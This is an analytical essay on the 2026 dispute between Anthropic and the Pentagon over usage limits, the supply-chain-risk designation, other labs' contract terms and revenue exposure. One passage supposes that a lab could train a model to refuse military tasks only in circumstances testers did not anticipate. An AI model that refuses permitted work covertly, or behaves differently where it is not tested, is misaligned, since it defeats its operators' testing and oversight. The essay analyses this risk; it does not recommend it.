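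A usage policy cannot switch a model off. Lin found that Anthropic's limits were purely contractual, that the company could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, and that it could not alter or disable a model once the Pentagon had installed it. Models from Anthropic and other labs do refuse some requests, but usually because of their training or a separate safety filter, so accepting an any-lawful-use term would not have removed those refusals. The government also argued in Lin's court that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract said, which implies that accepting the term would not have resolved that concern.

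The D.C. Circuit reasonably argued that the military will want new versions of Anthropic's models, since it cannot use models that remain "trapped in amber", and that Anthropic decides how to train each one. A company that feels strongly about a limit might train its next model to follow it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test every version before they use it, and they would probably notice a model that refused common military tasks. They could easily miss a refusal that occurs only in circumstances they had not thought to test, which are common in war.

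The risk is real, and it is a good reason to test a model carefully or buy a different one, but a weaker reason to treat the supplier as a security threat. By the government's own account in Lin's court, Claude was no more dangerous than any other model whose workings nobody fully understands. The remaining question was whether officials trusted the company. Like defenders of democratic authority, the majority in Washington thought this judgment belonged to the president and the defense secretary, who must decide "how best to balance the competing risks".

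### Anthropic's case

Anthropic's best argument is that it knows how its product fails. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. Manufacturers commonly tell buyers what a product is unfit for, and an engine maker can set a temperature limit without claiming a veto over air force decisions. The Pentagon could reply that an air force may run the engine hotter in an emergency and accept the risk itself. But the Pentagon's own Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing of autonomous weapons, so its policy was closer to Anthropic's position than the public dispute suggested.

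Anthropic had a different basis for its limit on surveillance, mainly the concern that AI lets a government combine lawfully collected data about Americans in ways that legislators never considered. That may well be true, but it is a judgment about what the law should be, and a software company has no special authority to make it. But Anthropic was only declining work, and it had offered to make itself easier to replace.

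The government also undermined its own claim that the company was dangerous. In April, while the government was defending the designation, White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on the Mythos model, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency had begun using it. The administration was still divided in September, when a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

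### What the other labs accepted

The other labs' contracts are mostly secret, so comparisons depend on excerpts that the companies released and on press reports.

| Company | Terms for classified military use in 2026 | Means of enforcing a limit |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Reportedly accepted all lawful uses in February | None made public |
| OpenAI | "All lawful purposes", with clauses on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance | Safeguards that OpenAI runs itself, and a right to end the contract |
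| Google | Reportedly any lawful government purpose, with a statement that the AI should not be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight | Reportedly no veto over lawful operations |
| Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia and others | Agreements announced in May for "lawful operational use" | None made public |
| Anthropic | Refused to drop its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans | The contract alone |

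Of the labs that accepted, OpenAI has the most detailed limits in its terms. Its model may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy "requires human control". But the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each strike, so the clause adds little to the Pentagon's existing restrictions. OpenAI says that the contract refers to the 2023 version of the directive, and that a later, looser version would not apply. If a court agreed, that would be a valuable protection now that Trump has ordered a rewrite of the directive.

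The way OpenAI delivers its model may limit the Pentagon more than the contract's wording does. The model runs in the cloud, not on the weapon, so a drone that has lost its radio link cannot use it to choose a target. The model can still help an officer draw up a list of targets beforehand. OpenAI also says it can end the contract if the government breaks the terms. However, Constantin (2026) points out in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that Trump's June memorandum bars suppliers from disabling or degrading, without prior approval, a model that forces depend on. OpenAI could perhaps decline to renew the contract, but it would find it hard to stop an ongoing use it objected to.

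Google's reported language is weaker. "Should not" normally expresses intent, and a contract that denies Google any veto over lawful operations leaves it able to do little more than object. None of the three known sets of terms appears to let a lab forbid a lawful use that the Pentagon wants.

That seems to be why the Pentagon could accept OpenAI's limits but not Anthropic's. The two companies stated similar red lines, but OpenAI defined its own largely by reference to law and policy, which the government interprets. Amodei told his staff that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater", but he was angry and describing a competitor that had just taken his customer, so the phrase deserves some skepticism. OpenAI said publicly that the government should not designate Anthropic a supply chain risk.

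### How much each lab depends on the military

A lab that earns a large share of its revenue from the Pentagon would have an obvious reason to relax its limits on military use. Dividing the $200 million ceiling of each 2025 agreement by the lab's annual revenue gives a rough maximum for that share. The revenue figures come from company statements and press reports.

| Lab | Annual revenue | $200 million as a share |
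|---|---|---|
| Google (Alphabet) | About $400 billion in 2025 | 0.05% |
| Anthropic | $14 billion, at the pace of February 2026 | 1.4% |
| OpenAI | About $13 billion in 2025 | 1.5% |
| xAI | About $430 million, at the pace of one reported quarter in 2025 | 47% |

The true shares were lower. Anthropic's agreement covered two years, so even if the Pentagon had spent the full amount, it would have supplied about 0.7 percent of the company's revenue each year. The Pentagon also did not have to spend up to the ceiling. When it announced OpenAI's agreement, it had committed only about $2 million of the $200 million.

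The calculation fits xAI, which is the smallest lab and apparently accepted the Pentagon's terms early, but it doesn't fit the others. OpenAI and Anthropic depended on the Pentagon almost equally but made opposite choices. Google depended on it least and still gave up its ban on weapons. Even xAI's figure is less informative than it looks, because SpaceX, which bought the company in February 2026, sells the Pentagon rocket launches and satellite services worth far more than any AI contract. A dispute over AI could put that larger business at risk.

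Anthropic had much more business at risk through other customers than its contract was worth. Defense contractors use Claude to write software, and many of them also work for civilian agencies and private customers. After Hegseth's announcement, more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic because they were worried about working with it. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a rival's model for a Food and Drug Administration project.

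Anthropic told the court that if the full set of restrictions took effect, it could lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and related clients, and "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026. A loss of $2 billion, the least that phrase can mean, would have been 14 percent of a year's revenue at the February pace. It would also have been ten times the ceiling of Anthropic's Pentagon agreement and twenty times the agreement's yearly value.

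The company had a legal reason to give a high estimate, and Lin's injunction blocked much of the threatened harm. Its sales also kept growing. By April it reported revenue at a pace of more than $30 billion a year, and the same loss would be less than 7 percent of that. A smaller or slower-growing lab might have found the threat harder to withstand.

Government lawyers told Lin that the designation under the 2010 law did not stop contractors from using Claude for civilian work, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. But the surviving designation rests on the 2018 law, and contractors may not want to test how far that law reaches. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that, after the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop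 using Anthropic's products altogether. Anthropic can therefore lose business from cautious contractors even where the law doesn't require them to stop using its products.

### Sales, state power, rivals and staff

Current military sales explain little because they were tiny for every lab except xAI, but hopes of future sales may explain more. A lab that expects armed forces to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI has a reason to become an acceptable supplier early, even if the first contract is small. Defense startups similarly treat a small order as evidence to show investors. Such hopes are hard to measure, and executives who say they want to help democracies may also be sincere.

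Anthropic kept its last two limits despite the government's threats, but it had already given up most of the others through ordinary bargaining in 2025, before any threat. Threats against one company can also influence its competitors, who saw the consequences of refusing. Google signed its reported terms in April, after the designation. It may have feared similar treatment or simply seen a business opportunity, and its 2025 decision to drop the weapons ban suggests that it would probably have accepted anyway.

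The existence of rival labs mattered most to the Pentagon's bargaining position. Claude had been the leading model on its classified networks, and replacing it took months. Constantin reports that by September the Pentagon's chief technology officer said about 90 percent of the classified AI work had moved to other suppliers and he expected the rest to follow by the end of the month. Without OpenAI, Google and xAI, Hegseth would have had to accept Anthropic's limits, do without a frontier model, or try to compel Anthropic under the Defense Production Act. He had threatened to use the Act when Claude was hardest to replace, so a lab with a scarce product may face coercion as well as win concessions.

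Staff had more influence in 2018 than they have had since. They now seem able to change some of a contract's wording but not to stop it. Google's employees ended its part in Maven in 2018, but when more than 600 of them reportedly asked Pichai to refuse classified military work in April 2026, the company signed anyway. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in a personal capacity supporting Anthropic while their employers were supplying the Pentagon. Public and internal criticism led OpenAI to add clearer language on domestic surveillance within days of announcing its agreement, and its head of robotics resigned.

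One reason may be that in 2018 an engineer who disliked military work could move to a comparable lab that did none. By 2026 almost every leading American lab sold to the Pentagon. Anthropic is a partial exception, although it never objected to military work as such. Its founders and staff had joined a company whose stated purpose was AI safety, and Anthropic told the court that giving up the limits would erode its founding purpose. Dropping the limits might have driven away employees it needed more than it needed the contract.

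### How far the dispute generalizes

Anthropic's dispute is a single case, and it involved an unusually combative administration. Trump called the company's leaders "Leftwing nut jobs", and a different defense secretary might have let the contract lapse without a designation. The public also hears mainly about negotiations that fail. Some labs may have persuaded the Pentagon to accept undisclosed limits, while others may have given up limits they never announced.

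Europe is a useful comparison because its governments have fewer labs to choose from. Constantin argues that the American dispute could not take the same shape there because the EU's AI Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes. On this view, a European lab that refused a military use would have to rely on its contract, with no designation to challenge and no regulator to appeal to. Constantin is right about the Act but overstates how different the dispute would be. The American dispute arose from purchasing law rather than AI regulation, and the EU's 2009 directive on defense procurement also lets a government exclude a supplier that it considers too unreliable to be a safe choice. A company can challenge that exclusion in a national court.

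A European government would find it harder to carry out such a threat. Mistral, the leading French lab, has been building defense models and announced a partnership with Helsing in 2025. If France excluded Mistral, it would probably have to buy from an American lab, which would defeat its aim of relying less on the United States. Mistral therefore has more bargaining power than Anthropic had in Washington, where three competitors were ready to sign.

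Mistral also has less reason to use that power. It is much smaller than OpenAI or Anthropic, so a defense contract of the same size would matter more to it. It appeals to European governments partly because it will not withdraw its models for foreign political reasons, and publicly refusing to serve the French armed forces would damage that reputation. Mistral has had no public dispute of this kind, so it is impossible to say whether the French government would tolerate a limit that the Pentagon would not.
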